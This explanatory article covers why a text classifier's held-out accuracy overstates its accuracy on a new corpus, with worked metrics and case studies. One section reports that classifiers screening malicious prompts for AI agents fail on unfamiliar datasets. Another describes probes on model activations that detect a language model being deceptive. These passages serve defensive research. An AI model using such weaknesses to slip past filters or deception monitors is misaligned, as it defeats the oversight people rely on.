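# Why in-distribution test accuracy overstates how well a classifier generalises, and how a small hand-annotated gold standard shows the gap

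## What accuracy on held-out data measures

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters, the filters that screen chatbot conversations for dangerous requests, and the programs political scientists use to sort thousands of speeches by topic. Developers usually train a classifier on examples rather than write its sorting rules by hand. They collect a corpus (a body of texts), have people assign each text a category, or label, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as often as possible.

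A classifier could label every training text correctly by memorising the texts, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to how well it works. Developers therefore set some labelled texts aside before training. They typically split the corpus at random, using about 80 per cent for training and holding out the rest as a test set. After training, they run the classifier on the test set, and the share of predictions that match the labels is the held-out accuracy. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

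Most people who want a classifier want to use it on texts from outside the collection that supplied its training data. That collection is the source corpus, and any other collection that someone wants to use or test the classifier on is a target corpus. Cross-corpus accuracy is accuracy on labelled texts from a target corpus, and the gap is held-out accuracy minus cross-corpus accuracy. Measuring the gap requires labels for some of the target texts. A gold standard is a set of carefully hand-labelled examples used as the reference for scoring.

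What held-out accuracy measures depends on how the developers split the corpus. Around 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs later trained a recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, which may be the first train-test split, according to Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Bledsoe's error rate applied to new writers. If he had shuffled individual characters instead, nearly every writer would have appeared in both parts, and the error rate would have applied to new characters from the same writers. The makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, instead removed a difference between the two parts. In the original data, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students.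 The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and drew both parts from the mixture.

### Accuracy and the other scores, on one example

Suppose a classifier sorts sentences from parliamentary speeches into economy, health and defence, and the held-out part contains 200 sentences. A confusion matrix counts them by true label and by prediction (all the numbers are invented):

| True label | Predicted economy | Predicted health | Predicted defence | Total |
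|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 135 | 13 | 2 | 150 |
| Health | 6 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| Defence | 9 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 40 | 10 | 200 |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is (135 + 24 + 8) / 200 = 167 / 200 = 0.835.

Recall is the share of a category's true members that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its predictions for that category that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which equals twice the number of correct predictions for the category divided by the sum of its row and column totals in the confusion matrix.

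| Category | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 135/150 = 0.90 | 135/150 = 0.90 | 270/300 = 0.90 |
| Health | 24/30 = 0.80 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 48/70 = 0.69 |
| Defence | 8/20 = 0.40 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 16/30 = 0.53 |

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recalls, (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.70. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, (0.90 + 0.69 + 0.53) / 3 = 0.71. In both, the 20 defence sentences count for as much as the 150 economy sentences.

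Some researchers calculate "macro-F1" differently, by averaging the precisions and the recalls first and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages, which here gives 0.73. Opitz (2024) warns in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. He also reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that only 23.8 per cent gave a formula for the score that decided the ranking.

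Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for agreement by luck. It began as a measure of inter-annotator agreement, that is, of how often two people working independently choose the same label. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) describes how it carries over to classifiers: one treats the program and the true labels as the two annotators. If the program handed out its 150, 40 and 10 predictions without regard to the text, it would still match the labels at a rate of

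$$p_e = \frac{150\cdot150 + 30\cdot40 + 20\cdot10}{200^2} = \frac{23{,}900}{40{,}000} = 0.5975,$$

and kappa is the share of the remaining room that the classifier covers: (0.835 − 0.5975) / (1 − 0.5975) = 0.59.

A rule that always predicts "economy" shows why these alternatives are useful. Its accuracy is 150 / 200 = 0.75, not far below the real classifier's, but its balanced accuracy is 0.33, its macro-F1 is 0.29 and its kappa is exactly 0.

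Accuracy is the average of the recalls for each category, weighted by the category's share of the data. A classifier with recalls of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40 on categories that make up 75%, 15% and 10% of the data therefore has an accuracy of 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.835. The low recall on the third category has little effect because that category is so small. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) derive this identity for two categories in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, and it holds for any number. Changing the shares therefore changes accuracy even if the recall for each category stays the same. Opitz shows that macro-F1 and kappa also change in that case, while balanced accuracy does not.

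### What the random split guarantees

Write $D$ for the source distribution, meaning whatever process produced the labelled texts of the source corpus: the choice of speeches, the rule for cutting them up, the people who labelled them and their instructions. Let $A_D$ be the probability that the classifier $f$ is right about a fresh text $x$ with label $y$ from that process. Held-out accuracy on a test set $S$ of $n$ texts is

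$$A_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Each test text comes from $D$, and the training algorithm had no access to it, so each term has expected value $A_D$. The average of $n$ such terms has expected value $A_D$ as well. That is the whole proof. It requires nothing of the classifier, which may be a list of keywords or a network with billions of parameters, and nobody needs to be able to describe $D$, since the random split makes the test set a sample from it whatever it is.

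The doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets out the conditions that the test texts are independent draws from $D$ and independent of the training data. Under these conditions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the gap between $A_S$ and $A_D$ with high probability, and the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

This argument concerns only the distribution the held-out data came from. Held-out accuracy by itself does not rule out any level of accuracy on another corpus. The invented classifier got 33 of its 200 held-out sentences wrong, an accuracy of 0.835. On a corpus made up entirely of sentences like those 33, its accuracy would be near 0, and on a corpus of sentences like the other 167 it would be near 1. Any prediction about a target corpus therefore needs a further assumption about how the target resembles the source.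 *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, by Hardt and Recht, describes generalisation in the theory's sense as "doing well on more data from the same source".

### Three parts of the gap

Real target corpora do resemble their sources to some degree, and the practical problem is to account for the difference that remains. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the bookkeeping when they built new test sets for two well-known image collections. They wrote it for error rates. For accuracy, with $D'$ as the target distribution and $S'$ as the labelled sample from it, the gap is

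$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

The bracket $A_{D'} - A_{S'}$ is only sampling error, from the chance selection of target texts. The bracket $A_D - A_{D'}$ is the real difference between the corpora. The bracket $A_S - A_D$ contains both the sampling error of the original test set and any inflation from developers using that test set more than once. Combining the two sampling errors leaves three parts: sampling error, repeated use and real difference.

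Suppose a classifier's held-out accuracy is 0.835 and its cross-corpus accuracy is 0.700, a gap of 0.135. Suppose also that its true accuracies, which nobody can observe, are 0.810 on the source and 0.720 on the target, and that repeated use of the held-out set inflated the held-out score by 0.010. Then 0.090 of the gap is a real difference in accuracy, 0.010 comes from repeated use, and 0.035 comes from chance in the two samples (0.015 in the source sample and 0.020 in the target sample).

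Repeated use of the same test set can make held-out accuracy consistently too high, and so can real differences between the test data and the data the classifier is later used on. Sampling error can distort a single comparison, but it averages out to zero, so it cannot explain a consistent overestimate.

Repeated testing on the same texts violates the independence condition, because a developer who tests a version, changes something and tests again is choosing a classifier partly by its luck on those texts. Hardt and Recht describe an extreme case. Someone produces $k$ classifiers that label a two-category test set of $n$ texts by coin flips, keeps those that score above one half, and combines them by majority vote. The vote's accuracy on the test set exceeds one half by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, but on new texts it is still no better than chance. (If the developer had fixed all $k$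 classifiers in advance, the largest gap between test accuracy and true accuracy among them would have grown only like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.) As a remedy, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed that developers access the test set only through an algorithm, which confirms a result that agrees with the training data and otherwise releases only a noisy figure.

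Choosing a model by its test score seems to inflate that score much less in ordinary practice than in the coin-flip case. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image and signal benchmarks and three language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random choices of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), then compared the test accuracy of the choice that scored best on a separate validation set with that of the choice that scored best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the score in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The average rise ranged from 0.08 percentage points on a large image collection to 2.81 points on a small language one, and in 35 of the 40 combinations it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

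Random search does not learn from earlier scores, but a person who makes changes after each result does, and the researchers expect that this can inflate scores more. The amount of feedback also matters. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) gives the smallest test set that can stay valid over $k$ submissions when a leaderboard scores several criteria at once. The required size grows only with the logarithm of $k$ if the number of criteria is fixed, but reaches the order of $\sqrt{k}$ if the number of criteria itself grows logarithmically.

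For a single classifier, the accuracies on the old and new test sets cannot show whether a drop comes from repeated use of the old set or from a real difference between the sets, because nobody observes $A_D$. Recht and colleagues therefore scored many models from a decade of research. The later models lost less accuracy on the new test set than the earlier ones. If repeated use were the main cause, they should have lost more, because they followed a longer history of tuning on the old set.

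The remaining gap is a real difference between the corpora, which more test data will not remove. Statisticians usually split it into a change in the inputs (the target corpus contains different sentences) and a change in the labels given the input (the same sentence would receive a different label in the two corpora). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures the change in labels only on the kinds of input that both corpora contain, since the labels cannot be compared elsewhere. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the same split and then searches for the subgroups in which performance falls most.

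For text, a finer division is more useful because it points to things a researcher can inspect. The corpora may differ in segmentation, the rule for dividing text into units, so that one contains sentences and the other whole speeches. They may also differ in label balance, the proportion of each category, or in vocabulary, which lowers lexical coverage (how many of the test data's words also occur in the training data). The people who labelled them may have understood the categories differently. Segmentation and vocabulary mainly concern the inputs, and the annotators' understanding mainly concerns the labels. Label balance affects both, since an ambiguous sentence is more likely to be about defence in a corpus full of defence debates.

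The four factors also overlap. Cutting speeches into clauses makes the units shorter, so each contains fewer familiar words, and it can change the mix of categories. The share of a gap that one factor explains therefore depends on what the researcher holds fixed. But a random split makes the training and test data alike in all four, up to chance, so held-out accuracy cannot show the effect of any of them.

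### Internal and external validity

Clinical researchers have long distinguished two kinds of validity. A drug trial has internal validity if the drug, and not some flaw in the experiment, produced the effect among the trial's own patients. It has external validity if the result also holds for the wider population. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to text classifiers in natural language processing (NLP), treating a classifier's command of the relevant features of language as the cause and its score as the effect.

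Their example of a failure within the experiment is a sentiment classifier trained on 500 customer emails from each of two companies. One company has happier customers, and its emails happen to carry the marker "FROM-ORG-A". A neural network scores over 90 per cent by using the marker, while a simpler program that relies on words such as "great" and "mediocre" scores 75 per cent. The network's score is a sound estimate of its accuracy on more emails from these two companies, as the random split guarantees, but it isn't evidence that the network can judge sentiment.

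Elangovan and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real system, a version of the language model BioBERT trained to find statements in biomedical abstracts that one protein phosphorylates another. They built a small decision tree that used only crude surface patterns, such as the distance between the two protein names. On the test set, the tree agreed with the true labels at a kappa of 0.55. When they fitted it to BioBERT's predictions instead, agreement rose to 0.73, so the predictions followed the surface patterns more closely than the true labels did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tree can only pick up patterns that the researchers thought of, the agreement is a correlation, and the method found no clear pattern on a second data set about chemicals and proteins.

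One suggested safeguard is to test the classifier on matched pairs. Each test sentence gets a slightly altered partner ("The movie is good", "The movie is bad"), and the classifier earns credit only if it labels both correctly. In a toy example, it labels four of six sentences correctly but only one of three pairs, so its score falls from 67 to 33 per cent.

External validity can fail even when a classifier has learned the right sort of cue. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly associates "good" with praise but then encounters "heartwarming", which was not in its training data. They insist on checking internal validity first, because developers are too quick to blame poor scores on other data on "out-of-distribution" texts. That term explains little until someone has defined the population the classifier is meant for. A classifier trained on IMDB film reviews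 might be meant for IMDB reviews, film reviews anywhere or restaurant reviews too, and which texts are out of distribution depends on that choice.

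## How large the drop is when the corpus changes

### From party manifestos to parliamentary speeches

The Manifesto Project is a research group that collects the election programmes of political parties. Its trained coders split each programme into short statements and assign each one a topic. Osnabrügge, Ash and Morelli (2021), in *Cross-Domain Topic Classification for Political Texts*, tested whether a classifier trained on these statements could also sort parliamentary speeches by topic. This is a fairly mild change of corpus, since parties write the manifestos, their members give the speeches, and both deal with the same policies.

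Their source corpus held 115,410 hand-coded statements from English-language manifestos in six countries. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word and short phrase a weight for every topic and picks the topic with the highest total. They trained it on 75 per cent of the statements and tested it on the rest. The target corpus consisted of speeches in the New Zealand Parliament from 1987 to 2002, and a Manifesto Project coder labelled 4,165 of them with the same topics. They ran everything twice, once with 44 narrow topics and once with 8 broad ones.

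| | Held-out manifesto statements | New Zealand speeches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 topics: accuracy | 0.641 | 0.507 | 0.134 |
| 8 topics: always predicting the commonest topic | 0.31 | 0.256 | |
| 8 topics: balanced accuracy | 0.504 | 0.451 | 0.053 |
| 44 topics: accuracy | 0.538 | 0.410 | 0.128 |
| 44 topics: always predicting the commonest topic | 0.13 | 0.19 | |
| 44 topics: balanced accuracy | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.123 |

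Sampling error cannot explain gaps of this size. With 4,165 speeches, the 95 per cent margin of error around 0.507 is about ±0.015, and the margin on the much larger held-out set is smaller.

Accuracy falls by about 13 points with both 8 and 44 topics, but with 44 the classifier loses more of its lead over a baseline that always predicts the most common topic. With 8 topics, the baseline does worse on the speeches than on the manifestos, so some of the fall in accuracy has nothing to do with the classifier, whose lead shrinks from 0.33 to 0.25. With 44 topics, the baseline does better on the speeches, and the classifier's lead falls from 0.41 to 0.22, a loss of nearly half. Balanced accuracy gives the same ordering. The mix of topics evidently matters, and a later section works out how much.

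Osnabrügge and colleagues were fairly pleased with these scores. They point out that in an earlier study, human coders who sorted 179 manifesto statements into only three categories matched the project's own coding between 59 and 70 per cent of the time. That is a good reason not to expect 95 per cent accuracy from any program. But inconsistent human coding doesn't explain the gap, because it lowers held-out accuracy too.

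The gap is about the same size with more complex classifiers. *Classifying multilingual party manifestos* (Aßenmacher, Sauter and Heumann, 2023) repeated the 8-topic transfer with BERT and DistilBERT, two neural language models that had learned general patterns of English from large amounts of text before being trained further on manifestos. BERT scored 0.698 on held-out statements and 0.561 on the speeches. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 0.687 and 0.567. The logistic regression, rerun on the paper's own download of the data, scored 0.641 and 0.506. The neural models were therefore about five points better on both corpora, but the gap was 0.136 for BERT, 0.120 for DistilBERT and 0.135 for the logistic regression.

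Aßenmacher and colleagues also tested DistilBERT on milder changes of corpus. When they trained it only on older manifestos and tested it on 27,764 statements from manifestos of 2019 to 2022, accuracy fell by less than one point, from 0.687 to 0.678. They had thought it might fall further, since the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were new subjects. They then trained it on six of the seven English-speaking countries in their version of the data and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each country. Accuracy averaged 0.603, about 8 points below the held-out figure. For this one model, the drop on speeches was larger, at about 12 points.

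### Leaving out one data set at a time

The manifesto study has a single source and a single target. When a task has many labelled collections, a researcher can leave each one out in turn and get a range of gaps. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for classifiers that flag malicious prompts sent to a language model. Developers of AI agents, which read emails and web pages as well as their users' requests, rely on these filters for safety, and published scores for them are often close to perfect.

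Fomin gathered 18 public data sets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious, and merged two that were nearly the same, which left 17. The classifier was again a logistic regression, but its inputs were activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Fomin tested it with both ordinary five-fold cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation tests on each data set in turn after training on the other 16. The method and the pool of prompts are the same in both, but only in cross-validation do the training data contain other prompts from the same data set as the test prompts.

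The main score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4 per cent to 8.8 per cent. Fomin got 0.999 and 0.920 with the larger Gemma-3-27B, and 0.998 and 0.829 with the small Qwen-3.5-2B, so the cross-validation scores were almost no help in predicting which model's activations would transfer worst.

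One reservation about the 0.912 is that Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds before calculating it. Each round trains a new classifier, and two classifiers need not put their scores on the same scale, so part of the drop may come from mixing scales. The accuracies for single data sets don't have this problem. Six of the data sets came with their own official test portions, which allows a direct comparison:

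| Data set | Gap in points | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy when left out of training | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 1.2 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 2,060 |
| deepset | 2.5 | 80.2% | 77.7% | 116 |
| enron | 16.6 | 99.2% | 82.6% | 4,000 |
| qualifire | 18.0 | 95.8% | 77.8% | 5,000 |
| mosscap | 20.1 | 99.5% | 79.4% | 27,728 |
| jayavibhav | 25.4 | 94.5% | 69.1% | 10,000 |

(The two accuracies in each row come from different samples of the same data set. With only 116 held-out prompts, the deepset figure could easily be off by seven points in either direction, so its small gap tells us very little.)

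### The classifier that recognises the data set

Fomin suspected that a classifier does so much better on prompts from a familiar data set because it can score well by recognising the data set. Six of the 17 data sets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. These 11 data sets supply 61 per cent of all the prompts, and for those prompts anything that identifies the data set, such as the layout of an email, also reveals the label. Someone who knew only which data set each prompt came from, and always guessed that data set's more common label, would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

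To see whether the activations carry this information, Fomin trained another classifier to predict which data set a prompt came from. It was right 89.1 per cent of the time on the raw activations, which the main classifier used, and 96.6 per cent of the time on activations processed by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into more interpretable features. Always guessing the largest data set would be right only 14 per cent of the time.

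This shows that the cue is available, and not that it causes the gap. Fomin identified 14 features, among the 50 with the largest weights, whose weight depended heavily on the presence of one particular data set. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Single-label data sets can't be the whole story either. On five data sets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, the gap was still 12.5 points. (Fomin left a sixth out of that figure because 95 per cent of its prompts are malicious.)

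Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, most of which aim to make a classifier rely less on where its training data came from. Accuracy in the leave-one-dataset-out test barely improved:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the data set | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the data set | −1.75 |
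| Give prompts from large data sets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each data set | 0.0 |
| Set the features that depend on particular data sets to zero (tested on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Fomin did not tune these exhaustively, so a better version of one might do more. In the second row, deleting the directions that identify the data set lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02, so the directions that identify the data set also help to identify malicious prompts. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one data set and fell by 34.4 on another, far more than the average change.

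The leave-one-dataset-out score may be too generous. Fomin found that 10.5 per cent of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another data set, so leaving out one data set doesn't always remove its prompts from training. Training on a related data set can also raise the score. Accuracy on two data sets that contain direct requests for harmful material averaged 71.1 per cent when Fomin left out one at a time, but fell to 44.6 per cent when he left out both.

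### Clinical notes, AI-written text and deception

Other studies from 2026 found the same pattern in quite different material, though the size of the drop varies widely. In *Clinical Intent Extraction*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) used one scheme to relabel five collections of clinical text, including hospital discharge notes and simulated conversations between doctors and patients. The task was to classify passages about a patient's next step by the type of action, such as a medication, a scan or an appointment. A logistic regression on words and word pairs, trained and tested on a mixture of the five collections, was right 79 per cent of the time. When they trained it on four collections and tested it on the fifth, its accuracy averaged 71 per cent.

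The average of 71 per cent describes none of the five collections well. Accuracy was 92, 86 and 80 per cent on three of them, above the 79 per cent for the mixture, but 54 and 43 per cent on the other two. The two low results came from the doctor-patient conversations and from notes in which doctors wrote their assessment and plan in free prose. The loss on a sixth collection could therefore be very different from the average of eight points. One annotator checked most of the labels under one scheme, so differences in how people understood the categories should explain little of this spread.

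Detectors of AI-written text have a simpler task, with only two categories, and often score nearly perfectly on held-out data. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, collected scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions, and had seven language models write a counterpart to each human text. They also removed giveaways such as section titles and "Certainly!". Detectors trained and tested on the same kind of text were almost always right. Accuracy fell to as low as 57 per cent, not much better than a coin flip, when they trained a detector on abstracts and tested it on news. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news, so the size of the drop depends on the training corpus as well as the test corpus.

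The choice of score also changes how large the drop looks. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) built two corpora of answers to questions, each half human and half machine-written. ChatGPT wrote the machine half of the first, HC3, and Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, wrote the machine half of the second, ELI5. They paired human and machine answers of similar length so that a classifier could not use length to tell them apart. They then trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on HC3. Its AUC fell only from 0.999 on held-out HC3 answers to 0.974 on ELI5, but its accuracy fell from 0.968 to 0.797.

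AUC and accuracy can differ because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off. This detector labels a text as machine-written if it scores above 0.5. The average score for human answers rose from 0.06 in the first corpus to 0.41 in the second, while machine answers scored close to 1 in both. Human answers therefore still mostly scored below machine answers, but about four in ten scored above the cut-off and were labelled as machine-written. These made up nearly all the errors. A few labelled answers from the second corpus would probably have been enough to choose a higher cut-off and recover much of the lost accuracy. For other detectors, the ordering got worse too. The AUC of a small convolutional network, which looks for short runs of characteristic words, fell from 0.9995 to 0.830.

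The detector with the higher held-out score can even do worse on a new corpus. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, compared Longformer, a neural model built for long texts, with a simple classifier that used 284 countable features of language, such as richness of vocabulary and the frequency of different verb forms. They trained both on ten kinds of text with machine-written versions from 30 language models. They then tested both on a corpus with four new kinds of text, where the machine-written part came from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol, which had supplied no training texts. Longformer's macro-F1 fell from 0.907 on held-out data to 0.703 on the new corpus, while the simple classifier's fell only from 0.832 to 0.811.

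The loss was larger than two points when El Attar and colleagues left out one kind of text together with one family of language models. Across all such combinations, the simple classifier averaged 0.602, compared with 0.787 when they trained and tested it on a single combination of text type and model.

Researchers who build probes for deception have started to treat the second corpus as the main test. These probes are classifiers that run on a language model's activations, like Fomin's, and are meant to detect when the model is being deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained theirs on 306 true facts. Each fact appeared twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, with the last five words cut off so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. They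 gave the probe only the activations from the unfinished fact, because the instruction contains the label.

Bajwa and Poesio held out 20 per cent of the facts, but a probe could do well on those by picking up something that merely correlates with deception in these artificial pairs. Their conclusions therefore rest on two other collections. One has 54 examples from 27 scenarios, in which an identical answer is honest or deceptive depending on the situation. The other has 742 examples from 371 role-playing scenarios, in which the honest and deceptive answers differ. They scored the probes by AUC because they saw no cut-off comparable between the training distribution and the new collections. That choice leaves out one way classifiers fail in practice, as Baidya's numbers show. By AUC, logistic regression detected deception better than a simpler method that compares the average activations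 of the two classes.

### Where the drop was small

In a few of these tests the drop was small. It was 1.2 points for the "safeguard" data set in Fomin's comparison and about 1 point for DistilBERT on later manifestos, and RoBERTa kept almost all of its AUC on the second corpus of answers.

A fourth case comes from literary studies. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) used a BERT classifier that sorts sentences of fiction by how they present space: as something characters move through, as atmosphere, as a view, as plain description, or not at all. The classifier had been trained on human-written fiction, and the study applied it to stories by four language models in English and German. To test it there, two annotators labelled 600 sentences from the AI-written stories by hand. The classifier was right on 78.0 per cent of them, and the annotators agreed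 with each other on 79.2 per cent. This compares the classifier with people rather than with its own held-out score, so it doesn't measure the drop in accuracy. But if trained readers agree on only 79 per cent of the sentences, a score of 78 leaves little room for improvement.

In these cases, the training data seems to have already contained something very like the target corpus. Rohrbacher and colleagues used sentences of fiction and the same five definitions for both corpora, and their stories opened with the first sentences of real novels. The later manifestos were the same kind of document as the earlier ones, and coders had split and labelled them by the same rules. Baidya's two corpora were also similar. About 69 per cent of the question-and-answer pairs in the first come from the Reddit forum that also supplied the human half of the second. Both were half human-written and half machine-written,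 and had been matched by length in the same way.

The evidence for "safeguard" is indirect. Fomin doesn't explain the small gap, but the two collections of harmful requests show how much a similar data set in the training data can help, and several of the other data sets cover similar kinds of prompts. He warns that the leave-one-dataset-out test will understate the loss in real use if the data sets share a methodology. On this reading, a small gap reflects how similar the two corpora are as much as how robust the classifier is.

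A classifier can do badly even on a new corpus that resembles its training data in some respects. When Xia and colleagues moved from abstracts to news, they kept the language model, the type of prompt and the share of human texts the same, but the detector did little better than chance. RoBERTa mislabelled four in ten human answers even though most of its training material came from the same forum.

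### The ImageNet replication of 2019 and its critics

The measured drop also depends on how researchers choose the new examples, as an older dispute about image classifiers showed. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and it was the standard test of progress in computer vision for most of the 2010s. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered photographs from Flickr and asked crowd workers whether each one showed a given category. The share of workers who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the category. The researchers then chose new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

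The classifiers of the time lost between 11 and 14 points of accuracy on the new photographs, even though the researchers had followed the original collection procedure. Recht and colleagues also built two test sets from photographs with higher selection frequencies. On one of them the average loss shrank to about 3 points, and on the other the classifiers did about 2 points better than on the original. All three sets came from the same pool of Flickr photographs, so the change in accuracy depended heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

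In 2020 Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was flawed. Asking a handful of workers gives only a noisy estimate of a photograph's true selection frequency, the share who would say yes if everybody were asked. On average, the same estimate implies a higher true frequency in a pool of mostly clear photographs than in a pool of mostly doubtful ones.

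An invented example shows the effect. Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph: clear ones, which 90 per cent of people would accept, and doubtful ones, which 50 per cent would accept. Suppose that 80 per cent of the original photographs are clear, but only 40 per cent of the new candidates from Flickr. Now take a photograph that 7 out of 10 workers accepted. A clear photograph gets exactly 7 acceptances with probability 0.057 and a doubtful one with probability 0.117. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the photograph is clear is

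$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.057}{0.8 \times 0.057 + 0.2 \times 0.117} = 0.66$$

if it comes from the original collection. If it comes from the Flickr candidates, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.4 and 0.6, and the chance is only 0.25. The average true selection frequency is then 0.76 for the original photographs and 0.60 for the new ones, although both groups scored exactly 0.7 with the workers. A researcher who matches the two on the observed figure ends up with a harder test set without intending to.

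Engstrom and colleagues estimated that, in the real data, biased selection accounted for about 8 points of the average 11.7-point drop. The remaining 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, still needed another explanation.

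## When training and test texts are cut into the same units

Before a classifier can label running text, somebody has to decide where one piece ends and the next begins. A rule such as "cut at every full stop" divides the corpus into pieces, which annotators then label. The classifier learns from pieces of that length and shape, and the random split draws the test pieces from the same set. Held-out accuracy therefore describes how the classifier performs on text cut by the same rule. Anyone with a new collection has to cut the text first, and may cut it differently.

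The way a text is cut into units also changes which labels are correct. Suppose a speaker in a parliamentary debate says, "New hospital beds will open this winter, but the navy must give up a frigate." If each sentence is one unit and the coder labels its main point, the correct label is health. If the rule also cuts between clauses, the first clause is health and the second is defence. A program that reproduced the sentence-level labels perfectly would be right on only one of the two clauses.

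Real collections contain many such sentences. For *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* (2019), Trautmann, Daxenberger and colleagues took 8,000 sentences on eight disputed topics from a web crawl and had crowd workers mark the exact words that argued for or against. Of the 4,500 sentences that contained an argument, 750 contained more than one. Some argued both ways, such as one saying that school uniforms may create unity but sacrifice individuality. When the researchers needed a single label for a sentence like that, they used the more frequent label in it and broke ties at random.

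### Correct boundaries and predicted ones

Researchers often test a program on hand-made boundaries, usually called gold boundaries. In real use, another program has to predict them. Work on discourse parsing shows how much worse programs do with predicted boundaries. A discourse parser links the units of a text, mostly clauses, to each other, for example when one clause gives the reason for another.

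In *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, Li, Huber and colleagues (2023) parsed STAC, a corpus of chat between players of an online game. Their parser inferred the links between units of dialogue from a language model's attention weights, which set how strongly the model's representation of one word draws on another. When they replaced the hand-made units with the output of a segmenter, a program that predicts unit boundaries, the parser's score fell by 6 to 8 points, even though the segmenter was good, with an F1 of 94.8 per cent.

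A rule that links each unit to the one before it lost the most, 7.9 points. The rule isn't trained, so its whole loss comes from the units. Part of the loss arises because each link joins two units. If a link counts only when both are right, about 0.948² = 90 per cent of the links can survive. That alone would lower the rule's score from 56.8 to about 51, and the actual score was 48.9.

The same thing happens with newspaper articles. Feng and Hirst (2014), in *Two-pass Discourse Segmentation with Pairing and Global Features*, gave one parser three versions of the same *Wall Street Journal* texts, divided into units by hand, by their own segmenter and by an older segmenter. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *RST Parsing from Scratch*, built a neural parser that finds unit boundaries as it parses, and compared it with the same design working from hand-made units.

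| Test | F1 with correct boundaries | F1 with predicted boundaries | Loss in points | Loss as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, best of 192 attention heads | 59.5 | 52.6 | 6.9 | 12% |
| Li and colleagues, link each unit to the previous one | 56.8 | 48.9 | 7.9 | 14% |
| Feng and Hirst, own segmenter | 85.7 | 78.7 | 7.0 | 8% |
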